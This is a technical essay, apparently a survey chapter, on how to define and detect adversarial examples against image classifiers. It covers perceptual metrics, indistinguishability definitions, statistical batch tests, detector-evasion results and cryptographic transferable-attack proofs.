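Because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, an attacker can try to fool the metric as well as the classifier. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) raises this objection, noting that small changes can reverse a metric's ranking of two pictures by similarity to a reference, while human judgments stay the same.

*E-LPIPS* (2019) had already attacked LPIPS in two ways. In the first attack, on 30 photographs, the researchers started from one picture and moved it as far as they could towards a different one while holding its LPIPS distance from the start fixed. The results looked wildly different from the original, so a small LPIPS distance is not sufficient for similarity. In the second, they kept the change small both to the eye and in L2 while raising the LPIPS distance as far as they could. It rose to 1.74 or 3.12 times the average distance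 between pictures in the dataset, depending on which network computed it, so a small LPIPS distance is not necessary for similarity either. Under deliberate attack, LPIPS therefore fails in the same two ways as the norm.

The human study by Laidlaw and colleagues only partly answers this. It included attacks optimized under an LPIPS bound, and people's judgements still tracked the LPIPS distance. But those attacks searched for pictures that fool a classifier, whereas the attacks in *E-LPIPS* searched for pictures on which LPIPS and people disagree most.

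The other reply is to make the metric harder to attack. *E-LPIPS* computes the distance over a collection of random transformations of both pictures, so an attacker has to fool many comparisons at once. The first attack moved the picture about five times farther in L2 under ordinary LPIPS than under *E-LPIPS*, so *E-LPIPS* reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. *R-LPIPS* proposes an adversarially robust version of the metric, arguing that distances built from a network's features inherit its sensitivity to attack along with its useful properties. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* predicts that stronger metrics will lead to stronger defences. But a metric that withstands the attacks its designers tried may still fail against a new one, as has happened repeatedly with classifiers, and checking it requires people to judge the pictures that the new attack produces.

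Papers such as *DASH* still used norms in 2025. In 2026, Borji used the L2 norm to set the size of a change, even though he regards Lp distance as an unreliable proxy for perceptual similarity. To test whether the resulting images were recognisable, he used other classifiers, CLIP and five human raters rather than SSIM or LPIPS. Five raters are too few to calibrate a distance, but researchers have collected human ratings on a much larger scale for attacks with no norm bound.

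## Indistinguishability as a test that a detector must fail

Computing a perceptual distance or a pixel norm requires the original picture, which a defender usually lacks. A definition that works without the original can be modeled on how cryptographers define secure encryption. In their definition, an observer called a distinguisher sees an encrypted message and guesses which of two texts it contains. The encryption is secure if no distinguisher with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance.

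Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply the same idea to adversarial examples. Their distinguisher is a function D that takes an input and outputs 1 for "adversarial" or 0 for "benign", and it represents whatever detection the attacked system has in place. Their Definition 4 starts from a set A of all adversarial examples and a set B of all benign samples, and counts an input x as indistinguishable if

ζ(n) = | Pr_{x←A}[D(x) = 1] − Pr_{x←B}[D(x) = 1] | = 0

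Here x ← A means that x is picked at random from A, and n is the total number of inputs in A and B. The detector's advantage, ζ (zeta), is the difference between the rates at which it flags adversarial and benign inputs. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat an advantage of exactly zero as a target, since they think n is too large in practice for anyone to reach it. They also offer a looser criterion that only requires ζ to shrink as n grows.

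Suppose a detector flags 7% of adversarial inputs and 5% of benign ones, so the gap ζ is 0.02. On a balanced mix of 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 benign inputs, it correctly flags 70 and correctly passes 950, so it is right on 1,020 of 2,000 inputs, or 51%. In general, a detector with a positive gap is right (1 + ζ)/2 of the time on a balanced mix. Real traffic is seldom balanced, and if only one input in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector will raise 7 correct flags and 4,995 false ones on 100,000 inputs, although ζ is still 0.02.

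The formula uses an absolute value because a defender who noticed that a detector flags benign inputs more often than adversarial ones could reverse its answers. A detector that flags 5% of adversarial inputs and 7% of benign ones therefore has the same advantage as one with those rates swapped.

### The human-like distinguisher and the attack game

For photographs, Fenaux and Kerschbaum want a "human-like distinguisher", whose capabilities match those of "a human or any human-made real-world system". They regard Lp norms and similarity scores as approximations of this distinguisher. Including any human-made system makes the category very broad. A program that reads the last bit of every pixel qualifies, although no person could see what it detects.

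The distinguisher also acts as a referee in a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The defender trains a model.
2. The attacker receives whatever information the threat model allows, a benign picture to start from if the attack needs one, and a distinguisher D′, which is either the defender's D or the attacker's best approximation of it.
3. The attacker generates a candidate and checks it with D′. If D′ flags it, the attacker tries again, and loses if the candidates start to repeat before one passes.
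4. The defender runs D on the candidate that passed. If D flags it, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the model labels the candidate, and the attacker wins if the label meets the goal of the attack, whether untargeted or targeted.

The attacker therefore has to avoid detection and mislead the model in the same round. Because models also make mistakes without any attack, Fenaux and Kerschbaum also play the game with benign inputs and subtract the square of the benign success rate from the square of the attack's success rate. An attack that succeeds 95% of the time on a model where benign inputs succeed 25% of the time scores 0.95² − 0.25² = 0.84.

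An attacker can win this game without its pictures being indistinguishable from benign ones. If the detector never flags the attacker's pictures and the model gets all of them wrong, the attacker wins every round. But if the same detector flags 5% of benign pictures, ζ is 0.05, because it flags the attacker's pictures less often than benign ones.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum illustrate the game with projected gradient descent. The distinguisher is a norm check, which outputs 0 if the L∞ distance from the original is within the customary budget for the dataset, and 1 otherwise. The attacker knows the rule exactly, so D′ = D. The attack stays within the budget, so every candidate passes and the outcome depends only on the model's label.

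This turns the norm bound into a very weak detector. It never flags an attack within the budget, and it never flags an unaltered picture, which is at distance zero from itself. Its advantage is therefore zero against every such attack, even one that is detectable from the last bit of every pixel. The defender also can't run the norm check in this game, because D receives only the candidate in step 4, whereas the attacker's D′ receives both the candidate and the starting picture in step 3 and can measure the distance between them.

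### Problems with the definition

Definition 4 describes a single input as indistinguishable, but its formula depends only on A, B and D. Suppose an attacker makes 100 pictures, five of which have an obvious red stamp, and the detector flags exactly those five. If it also flags 5% of benign pictures, ζ is zero and all 100 pictures count as indistinguishable, including the five that the detector flagged.

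The result also depends on which detector the definition uses. A detector that always outputs 0 has zero advantage against any attack, even one that covers the picture with visible text. So does a detector that outputs a random bit regardless of the picture.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum don't specify how to draw x from A or from B, and the choice can change ζ. If every member of a set is equally likely, a type of photograph that people upload daily counts the same as one they upload once a year, and attacks that nobody would send still count. Suppose A has 1,000 members and the detector flags 70 of them, so a uniform pick gives the 7% in the earlier example. An attacker who knows the detector will send only the other 930. The flag rate on attacks then falls from 7% to zero while the rate on benign inputs stays at 5%, so ζ rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

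### From one detector to a class of detectors

A simple way to fix the sampling problem is to replace the two sets with two probability distributions. P describes the inputs that a particular attack procedure produces, and Q describes the inputs that benign users send. Indistinguishability is then a property of the procedure, which also removes the difficulty with single inputs.

To deal with useless detectors, the definition has to cover a whole class 𝒟 of them and require that even the best has no advantage:

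sup_{D∈𝒟} | Pr_{x∼P}[D(x) = 1] − Pr_{x∼Q}[D(x) = 1] | = 0

"Sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. Adding the always-0 detector to the class now causes no problem, because only the best detector counts.

If the class has no restrictions, the best advantage is the total variation distance between P and Q. Suppose only four pictures exist:

| Picture | Share of benign inputs | Share of attacker's inputs |
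|---|---|---|
| W | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| X | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A detector that flags W and Z flags half of each group, so it has no advantage. A detector that flags only Z flags 20% of the attacker's inputs and 10% of benign ones, an advantage of 0.1. No detector can do better, because Z is the only picture that the attacker sends more often than benign users do, and flagging any other picture adds at least as much to the benign rate as to the adversarial one. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns is also 0.1. This distance is zero only if the columns are identical, so an attacker who wants to defeat every detector has to send each input exactly as often as benign users do.

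We can also use the table to interpret a single input. Receiving Z doubles the odds that the sender is the attacker, while receiving X leaves them unchanged.

Most uses call for a narrower class of detectors, such as people who look at a picture for one second, or programs with limited computing time. Whoever makes the claim has to specify the class and include some capable detectors in it, or the requirement is as empty as before. To compare a picture with its original, the detector can take two pictures instead of one, but the definition then also needs benign pairs. If a benign pair is always two exact copies, a program that checks for equality has an advantage of 1 against any change. If the benign pairs include ordinary compression or resizing, the attacker has some natural variation in which to hide a change.

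### Testing batches of inputs

Whether norm-bounded examples pass this kind of test is an empirical question, and statisticians already had suitable tools. A two-sample test takes two batches of data and decides whether they come from the same distribution. The version that researchers have mostly used for adversarial examples relies on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, write as

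MMD(P, Q; F) = sup_{f∈F} | E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] |

where X comes from P, Y comes from Q, and E is the average. If every function f in F outputs only 0 or 1, each f is a detector and the MMD is the best advantage in the class. In practice, F contains smoother functions with graded outputs, which a kernel determines. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are, and the squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.

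To run the test, a defender computes the MMD between a trusted benign batch and a suspect batch. The defender then repeatedly shuffles all the inputs together, splits them at random and recomputes the MMD. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the defender rejects the suspect batch. This falsely rejects about 5% of benign batches.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried this on handwritten digits (MNIST), Android programs and medical data. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test rejected all 200 batches they drew. On MNIST, that took batches of 50 images for the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.275, and 100 for an attack that alters a small number of pixels. Batches of 500 were not enough for an attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel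 per digit.

They also argued that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the model would get them right. This is reasonable if the attack nearly always works and the model rarely errs on benign inputs, but it doesn't show that a test without the correct labels can find the difference.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ran the same test on examples from their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes misclassification and was not designed to evade the test. The test failed to detect the examples in batches of 100, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with a batch of 10,000. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples unless the tests were significantly modified.

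Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure and attributed it to the test. The earlier studies used an untuned Gaussian kernel, which compares raw pixels and gives no special weight to the places where the two groups differ. The shuffling also assumes that inputs are independent, but an attacker may produce several pictures from one original. Gao and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with a trained classifier's internal features, tuned the kernel on part of the suspect batch, and replaced the shuffling with a method that allows for dependence. With batches of 500 pictures, the new test detected the attacks more often than any other test they tried, at budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. The earlier result therefore showed that one class of detectors had little or no advantage against a kind of attack that a different class detected much better.

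By 2026, tests used much smaller batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, observe that the MMD mainly compares the centres of two groups. Their test measures how widely the features spread and how much they move when someone adds random noise to the picture. Against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, half the usual one, it rejected essentially every batch of ten pictures, while the test of Gao and colleagues rejected 29%. Its false-alarm rate is at most 5%, so its advantage on batches of ten is about 0.95. When the attack also tried to minimise the test's score, the rejection rate fell to 82% for batches of ten but was still 99.8% for batches of twenty.

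An attacker can make detection harder by sending a smaller share of adversarial inputs. If a share λ of a stream is adversarial and the rest is benign, its total variation distance from a purely benign stream is λ times that of a fully adversarial stream. The table shows how often two tests rejected batches of 50 pictures as the benign share rose.

| Benign share of the batch | Gao and colleagues' test | Zhou and colleagues' test |
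|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 40% | 34% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 35% |
| 100% (false alarms) | 4% | 4% |

With ten adversarial pictures among forty benign ones, the older test is nearly useless. Zhou and colleagues point out that these tests check for a change in distribution, whatever its cause. If many customers bought a new phone with a different camera, the test might reject their photographs as well.

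Norm-bounded examples are therefore distinguishable as a population, at least for the attacks in these experiments. People who look at the pictures one at a time may notice nothing, but a program given a few dozen can often detect that something has changed, though it can't identify which pictures are responsible.

### Single inputs and attackers who know the detector

Blocking an attack usually requires a verdict on each input. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, nine of which work on single inputs, and found that six of the ten were much weaker than their designers believed even when the attacker did not know about them. For some of these, the reported rates of correct and false flags give the advantage directly:

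| Detector | Data | Adversarial flagged | Benign flagged | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to treat adversarial examples as a separate class | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% | 0.53 |
| Statistical check on inner layers, first stage | MNIST | 62% | 37% | 0.25 |
| Statistical check on inner layers, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% | 0.16 |

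These false-alarm rates would be too high for a working system, but the advantages are far from zero. The CIFAR-10 pictures in the second row differ from their originals by an average L2 distance of only 0.169. Human judges can't see a change that small even when they compare the pictures side by side, but a trained network can detect it.

Carlini and Wagner then let the attacker know about the detector and search for images that would fool both the detector and the classifier. All ten detectors failed. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. Against the detector in the second row, the average distance rose to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible. Grosse and colleagues had added an extra output for adversarial inputs to their model. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the examples from an attacker who didn't know about the detector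 and none from an attacker who did. The informed attacker's changes were only about 10% larger.

Several supposed signs of an attack turned out to be artifacts of the dataset. One detector relied on a statistical pattern that came from the blank borders of MNIST digits, which are black in benign images but which the attacks had turned faintly grey. The pattern was absent in CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such borders. Another detector scored how typical each image was of its class, but on CIFAR-10 the altered image scored higher than the original 80% of the time.

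For each of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found an attack that evades it. This is a weaker result than indistinguishability for a class, which requires one attack that leaves every detector in the class without an advantage, including detectors that the defender trains after seeing the attack. Evading a detector may not even bring its ζ to zero. If the second detector in the table flagged none of the new pictures but still flagged 28% of benign ones, reversing its answers would give it an advantage of 0.28.

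The defender's difficulty has a more general explanation. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector that labels a benign picture x correctly and, for every picture within a distance ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. He shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that withstands all attacks within ε/2, with no option to reject:

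- Given an altered picture within ε/2 of x, run the detector, and use its label if it gives one.
- If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search must succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The search would take far too long to run in practice, so this doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, but it can be used to check whether a claim is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, whereas the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

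This is compatible with the success of batch tests. Tramèr's result concerns a detector that must handle the worst-case picture near x, while a batch test only has to detect that a group of pictures, taken together, is unusual.

Recent work largely accepts that defences should be tested against attacks tailored to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them with such attacks. It notes that one study broke all thirteen of the 2018–2020 defences it examined. *GraphRectify* (2026), which reuses detectors across different networks, includes in its final evaluation attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

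Other detectors examine the history of queries, since an attacker without access to the model's parameters has to submit many similar pictures to find one that works. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that two standard attacks of this kind never succeeded against its detector, whereas on ImageNet they beat an earlier detector, Blacklight, 35% and 55% of the time. An adaptive attack did get through, but the paper says it had to add so much noise that it defeated its own purpose. This is encouraging for the defence, but a failed evasion attempt can reflect a poor attack. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested caught 60% of their examples after a first attempt to evade it, then failed once they changed what the attack was optimising.

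## Why perfect indistinguishability is hard to reach in large input spaces

Definition 4 requires an advantage of exactly zero, so evading every detector in use today is not enough to satisfy it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum claim without proof that the number of inputs, n, is too large in practice for an attacker to reach zero advantage. Four arguments could support this claim, but they rely on different assumptions, and not all of them depend on n.

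### Exact ties between finite sets

If a detector flags i of the a adversarial inputs in set A and j of the b benign inputs in set B, it flags the same fraction of each set only when i·b = j·a. With 1,000 members in A and 1,001 in B, this happens only if the detector flags nothing or everything, because 1,000 and 1,001 have no common factor greater than 1. With 1,000 members in each set, the fractions are equal whenever i = j, but flagging one more member of A then raises ζ to 0.001.

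Detectors with an advantage of zero also become rarer as the sets grow. If each set has two members, 6 of the 16 possible detectors have zero advantage. With m members in each set, the share is the binomial coefficient C(2m, m) divided by 2^(2m), which is close to 1/√(πm). This is about 1.8% when m is 1,000 and 0.06% when m is a million.

This is probably the simplest reading of the claim, but it is weak support for it. The average advantage over all possible detectors shrinks at the same rate as the share of detectors with exactly zero advantage, from about 0.018 with 1,000 members in each set to 0.0006 with a million. As the sets grow, a randomly chosen detector is therefore more likely to have a negligible advantage, even though it is less likely to have none.

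The argument also assumes that every member of a set is equally likely. An attacker who can choose how often to send each input doesn't have to rely on coincidence. If a known detector flags 5% of benign inputs, the attacker can send a flagged input 5% of the time and an unflagged input 95% of the time, which makes ζ exactly zero for any n.

To evade every detector, an attacker must send each of the n possible inputs as often as it occurs among benign inputs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so n is about 10^7398. An attacker can match these frequencies by forwarding randomly chosen benign images, but it is hard to match them while also making the model err more often than usual.

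### The success bound

Let Q be the distribution of benign inputs, P the distribution of the attacker's inputs, f the model and h the ground-truth function. Let M = { x : f(x) ≠ h(x) } be the set of inputs the model gets wrong. The natural error rate is Q(M), the share of benign inputs that fall in M, and the attack's success rate is P(M).

Now consider a detector that flags exactly the inputs in M. Its advantage is |P(M) − Q(M)|, which can't exceed the total variation distance, because that is the largest advantage any detector can have. Therefore

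P(M) ≤ Q(M) + TV(P, Q)

An attack's success rate is at most the natural error rate plus the total variation distance between the adversarial and benign input distributions. If that distance is zero, the attack is perfectly hidden, but the classifier errs on its inputs only as often as on benign ones. The attack would therefore score zero on the measure that Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose, which compares an attack's success with that of benign inputs. It would never succeed against a model that makes no errors on benign inputs.

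For a targeted attack, M contains only the inputs to which the model wrongly gives the attacker's chosen label. With 1,000 labels and a natural error rate of 24.4%, these make up an average of 0.024% of benign inputs per label, so a perfectly hidden targeted attack would almost never work.

Real attacks are far from this limit. In results compiled by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, an attack called LGV succeeded 97.1% of the time against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, when it had access to the network's parameters. They put the network's natural error rate at 24.4%, so the total variation distance between the attack's images and benign ones must be at least 0.971 − 0.244, or about 0.73. The two figures come from different papers, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum mark such substitutions as unreliable, but the gap is wide enough that an error of a few points would make little difference. For a ResNet-50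 with a defence, they list a 69.6% success rate and a 37.4% natural error rate, so the distance must be at least 0.32.

The success bound quantifies Grosse and colleagues' argument that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data. It doesn't depend on n or image size, so it would also apply to a model with only four possible inputs. It also doesn't provide a way to find the difference, because the detector in the proof has to know the correct label of every input.

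### Small changes in many dimensions

The number of coordinates, d, matters when a detector is built to look for a particular kind of change. Suppose each coordinate of a benign input is a known average plus independent Gaussian noise, and the attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.01 noise standard deviations in a known direction. The shift is almost undetectable in a single coordinate, where the best detector's advantage is 0.004.

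With many coordinates, the best detector adds up the deviations from the average, counting each one as positive if it goes in the direction of the shift. The shifts add up to 0.01·d, but the random noise partly cancels out, and its standard deviation grows only with √d. The signal is therefore 0.01·√d standard deviations. The detector flags an input if the sum is more than halfway between its usual value and its value under attack, which gives an advantage of

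2Φ(0.005·√d) − 1

This is the earlier formula for a classifier that adds noise to its inputs, except that the noise here is in the data.

The L∞ norm of the shift is the same for every d, so all these attacks satisfy the same norm bound. To keep the detector's advantage constant, an attacker would have to shrink the shift per coordinate in proportion to 1/√d. Small shifts add up across coordinates, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes fool a linear model, and the same accumulation lets the detector find the attack.

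Detection is much harder if the detector doesn't know the direction of the shift. If the attacker randomly chooses whether to move each coordinate up or down for every input, the detector can't tell which deviations to count as positive. It can only look for a slight increase in the variance of each coordinate, from 1 to 1.0001. If a is the shift in noise standard deviations, the detector's advantage is at most ½√(cosh(a²)^d − 1), which is roughly a²·√(d/8) when small.

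| Type of picture | d | Known direction | Random direction for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.11 | at most 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.22 | at most 0.002 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.95 | at most 0.014 |

A defender would need about three billion coordinates to reach an advantage of 0.95 against random directions. But an attacker who needs to fool a model can't choose directions entirely at random. If the attacker used the fast gradient sign method, for example, a defender who owns the model may be able to work out roughly which way each pixel moved. If the attacker reuses one pattern, the defender can also estimate the pattern by comparing several inputs.

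Real pixels don't have independent noise. As an extreme case, suppose that natural variation only lightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. A uniform shift of 0.01 standard deviations then gives a detector an advantage of 0.004 for any number of pixels d, because extra pixels add no information. A shift that raises some pixels and lowers others would be detectable with certainty, however small, because benign pictures never vary that way. High dimension gives a detector many directions to test, but an attacker can still avoid detection by changing the input in directions where benign inputs vary a lot.

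### Checking that two distributions match

If an attacker copied the benign distribution, confirming it would be extremely hard. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015) describes two versions of the problem of deciding whether two distributions are the same. In identity testing, the tester knows one distribution and sees only samples from the other. In closeness testing, the tester sees only samples from both. A defender with a store of benign photographs faces closeness testing, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs.

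Let η be the smallest difference the test must detect, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. The test should accept equal distributions and reject those that differ by at least η, and be right at least two-thirds of the time. The table gives the number of samples needed, up to constant factors, with an example for η = 0.2.

| Method | Samples needed | One million possible inputs |
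|---|---|---|
| Identity testing | √n/η² | 25,000 |
| Closeness testing | the larger of n^(2/3)/η^(4/3) and √n/η² | 85,500 |
| Naively learning the distributions first | at least proportional to n | about 1,000,000 |

*A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a simple test that achieves the first rate. For the second, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, present a test and show that no other can improve on it by more than a constant factor. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) notes that an earlier version's proof of a lower limit of about n^(2/3) for closeness testing had gaps, which later work by Valiant filled.

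The √n appears because the defender has to wait for repeated inputs. Suppose benign users send each of a million pictures equally often, while the attacker uses only half of them, chosen in secret. The total variation distance is 0.5, but the defender has no evidence of which source is sending the pictures until one repeats. The first repeat comes after about 1,250 pictures from benign users and about 890 from the attacker, so the defender needs on the order of a thousand pictures.

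These numbers are impractically large for realistic inputs. A 28 × 28 image of black or white pixels has about 10^236 possible versions, and the square root of that is about 10^118, which is more samples than any defender will ever collect.

These rates are consistent with the earlier tests that caught attacks in batches of ten, because those tests looked for particular kinds of difference that attacks tend to leave, while the rates apply to a tester who has to detect every possible difference of size η. A small batch can show that two distributions differ, but no feasible number of samples can rule out every difference in an input space this large. Even with unlimited time, a test of this kind can't establish that the advantage is exactly zero, because it may give either answer when the difference lies between zero and η.

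### When the input does not settle the truth

The success bound requires M to be a set of inputs, so whether the model is wrong must depend only on the input the detector receives. Suppose identical twins, Carla and Dana, use a door camera that produces exactly the same pictures of both. Carla uses the door 90% of the time, and the model labels every picture of either twin "Carla", so its natural error rate is 10%. If Dana tries to pass as Carla, the model is wrong every time, but no detector that receives only the pictures has any advantage in detecting the attack.

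The bound applies again if the detector can also see who is at the door. The benign pairs of picture and person are 90% Carla and 10% Dana, while the attacker's are all Dana, so the total variation distance is 0.9, which equals the difference between the two error rates.

Perfect illusory attacks on agents that act over time exploit the same gap, since the right action can depend on a state of the world the agent never observes. Attacks that use identically rendered text also exploit it, because a reader sees the same characters on the screen but the model receives different character codes.

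### Detectors with limited computing power

A photograph usually determines its correct label, so the success bound holds. But the bound's proof relies on a detector that flags exactly the model's mistakes, and a defender who had one could correct those mistakes instead of detecting attacks. The bound therefore guarantees that adversarial inputs differ from ordinary ones, but not that anyone can compute the difference.

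Cryptographers deal with this by restricting the detector's computing power. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, represent a detector as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates. They define indistinguishability with a guessing game:

1. A sender tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions, and draws an input from the chosen one.
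2. The circuit receives the input and guesses which distribution it came from.

The two distributions are γ-indistinguishable for circuits of size S if every circuit of that size guesses correctly with probability at most ½ + γ. Since a detector with advantage ζ is right (1 + ζ)/2 of the time on a balanced mix, γ is half of ζ. Both S and γ may depend on the input length.

Detectors limited to a fixed number of gates form a much narrower class than unrestricted detectors. A bound that Głuch and colleagues use in a proof implies that circuits with s gates can represent at most (3s²)^s different detectors. For a million gates, that is about 10^(12.5 million). An unrestricted detector can give either answer to each input, so there are 2^n of them, where n is the number of possible inputs. For CIFAR-10, n is about 10^7398. Almost all of these detectors are far too large for anyone to build, perhaps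 including the one that would reveal a given attack.

### Transferable attacks

Głuch and colleagues use this definition to describe an attack that fools every defender of limited size. Let r be the error rate that an honest learner can achieve on benign inputs (they write it as ε). In a transferable attack, the attacker sends a batch of inputs without seeing the defender's model, and two things must be true of every defender circuit up to a certain size:

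- with at least a stated probability, it answers more than a share 2r of the batch wrongly, and
- its advantage at telling the batch from a benign one is below a stated limit.

They prove that at least one task admits such an attack if fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, is secure. The task's inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the benign inputs are encrypted, and the defender must return an encrypted label for each of those.

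The attacker learns roughly where the line is from about 900/r labelled samples. It then picks points close to its estimate, where mistakes are most likely, encrypts them, and mixes them with ordinary unencrypted points in the same proportions as benign traffic. The defender can't tell an encrypted borderline point from any other encrypted point. It also can't just answer correctly, because a circuit of limited size can't read enough samples to locate the line precisely. In the proof sketch, the defender gets about 5r of the inputs wrong.

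In the formal theorem, the attacker's circuit has about 1,000/r^1.3 gates and sends a batch of 16/r inputs. Defenders may have up to 1/(100r²) gates, which is more than the attacker has once r falls below about 7 in 100 million. Each such defender, with probability at least 0.9, gets more than a fraction 2r of the batch wrong. The defender's advantage at detecting the attack is negligible, which in cryptography means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter (a number that sets the strength of the encryption).

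The success bound still holds here. Głuch and colleagues prove a related result, that a batch from a transferable attack must be statistically far from a benign batch. For the parameters above, their formula gives a total variation distance of at least 0.40, and applying the success bound to whole batches raises this lower bound to about 0.80. The batches therefore differ greatly, but no defender of the permitted size can detect the difference. Both proofs use a distinguisher that checks whether answers are correct, and Głuch and colleagues point out that a circuit of limited size may be unable to do this.

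The attack uses an encryption scheme whose security rests on the unproven assumption that a problem about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard even to approximate. Cryptographers widely believe this, but an efficient algorithm for the problem would break the scheme and remove the guarantee. Głuch and colleagues show that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because any transferable attack yields two distributions that are easy to sample and statistically far apart, yet indistinguishable to small circuits.

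Another limitation is that the task isn't ordinary classification, because the same label can be encrypted in different ways and each encrypted input therefore has many valid answers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) removes this limitation and relies only on ordinary public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it.

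In their simplest example, a benign input consists of a public key, a bit y, and an encrypted copy of y. The correct label is the encrypted bit, and a model can get every benign input right by reading the visible one. The attacker replaces the visible bit with a random one, so it is wrong half the time. No efficient defender can then predict the label noticeably better than by guessing, or detect whether the two bits match. The attacker has to choose at random because if the bits always differed, a defender could reverse the visible bit and be right every time.

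The natural error rate in this example is zero and the attack succeeds half the time, so the success bound requires a total variation distance of at least 0.5. The actual distance is 0.5 (apart from any chance overlap in the encryption), because half of the attacker's inputs contain a mismatch that never occurs in benign inputs. Anyone with the secret key could detect the mismatch immediately.

The same paper extends any classification task so that such an attack is possible. It attaches an encrypted 0 to every benign input and changes the labeling rule so that an encrypted 1 would reverse the correct label. Benign inputs keep their original labels, and the attacker replaces the encrypted 0 with an encrypted random bit. This works in principle for photographs, but only with an attached code that can change their correct label, so the task is no longer photograph classification in the usual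 sense.

It is unknown whether ordinary photograph classification has a transferable attack. Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence if the stronger party has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, but the guarantees are weak. In one setting, the attack makes small defenders err at least 21% of the time on average while changing their flag rates by at most 0.02. The defence, against any small attacker, either errs at most 54% of the time on average or changes its flag rate by at least 0.001.

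### Tasks with simple rules

Transferable attacks are impossible for some tasks. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Lines through the centre of a circle have a VC dimension of 2 because they can give some pairs of points all four combinations of two labels, but cannot give any set of three points all eight. When the VC dimension is low, any two rules that fit a moderate number of labelled samples can disagree on only a small share of benign inputs.

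Głuch and colleagues use this to build a defence that works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The defender learns a rule from fresh benign samples, then runs an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues that rejects inputs in the suspect batch on which the learned rule is unreliable. The algorithm rejects few inputs from a benign batch, and in any batch, the learned rule makes few mistakes on the inputs that remain. The defender raises an alarm if the algorithm rejects more than two-thirds of r. An attacker who causes many mistakes therefore also causes many rejections, and can't satisfy both conditions of a transferable attack.

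The result rules out transferable attacks only if the VC dimension grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input and the defender can efficiently find a rule that fits its data. The public-key example shows why the second condition is needed. A secret key of 1,000 bits determines the labelling rule, so there are at most 2^1000 rules and their VC dimension is at most 1,000. The defence therefore needs only a feasible number of samples, but finding a key that fits them would break the encryption.

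### Photographs that nobody altered

An attacker can also search through ordinary photographs for one that the model misreads, and submit it unchanged. A norm check gives it a distance of zero, and no forensic examination can find tampering, because there was none. The same photograph would have been a benign input if a customer had sent it. Whether it counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition. Fenaux and Kerschbaum require an input specifically crafted to cause an error, and this attacker has only chosen one.

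An attacker who sends only photographs that the model misclassifies still changes the input distribution. The attack succeeds 100% of the time, while the natural error rate is 24.4%, so the total variation distance is 0.756. A detector that knew the correct labels could achieve an advantage equal to this distance by flagging every mistake. Without the labels, a detector may still have some advantage if misclassified photographs tend to be blurred or cluttered, or if the model is less confident about them.

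A single photograph gives only weak evidence of an attack, even when its correct label is known. This attacker's photographs are about four times as likely to be misread as a random benign user's. If one photograph in 1,000 comes from the attacker, a misread photograph has only about a 0.4% chance of being the attacker's.

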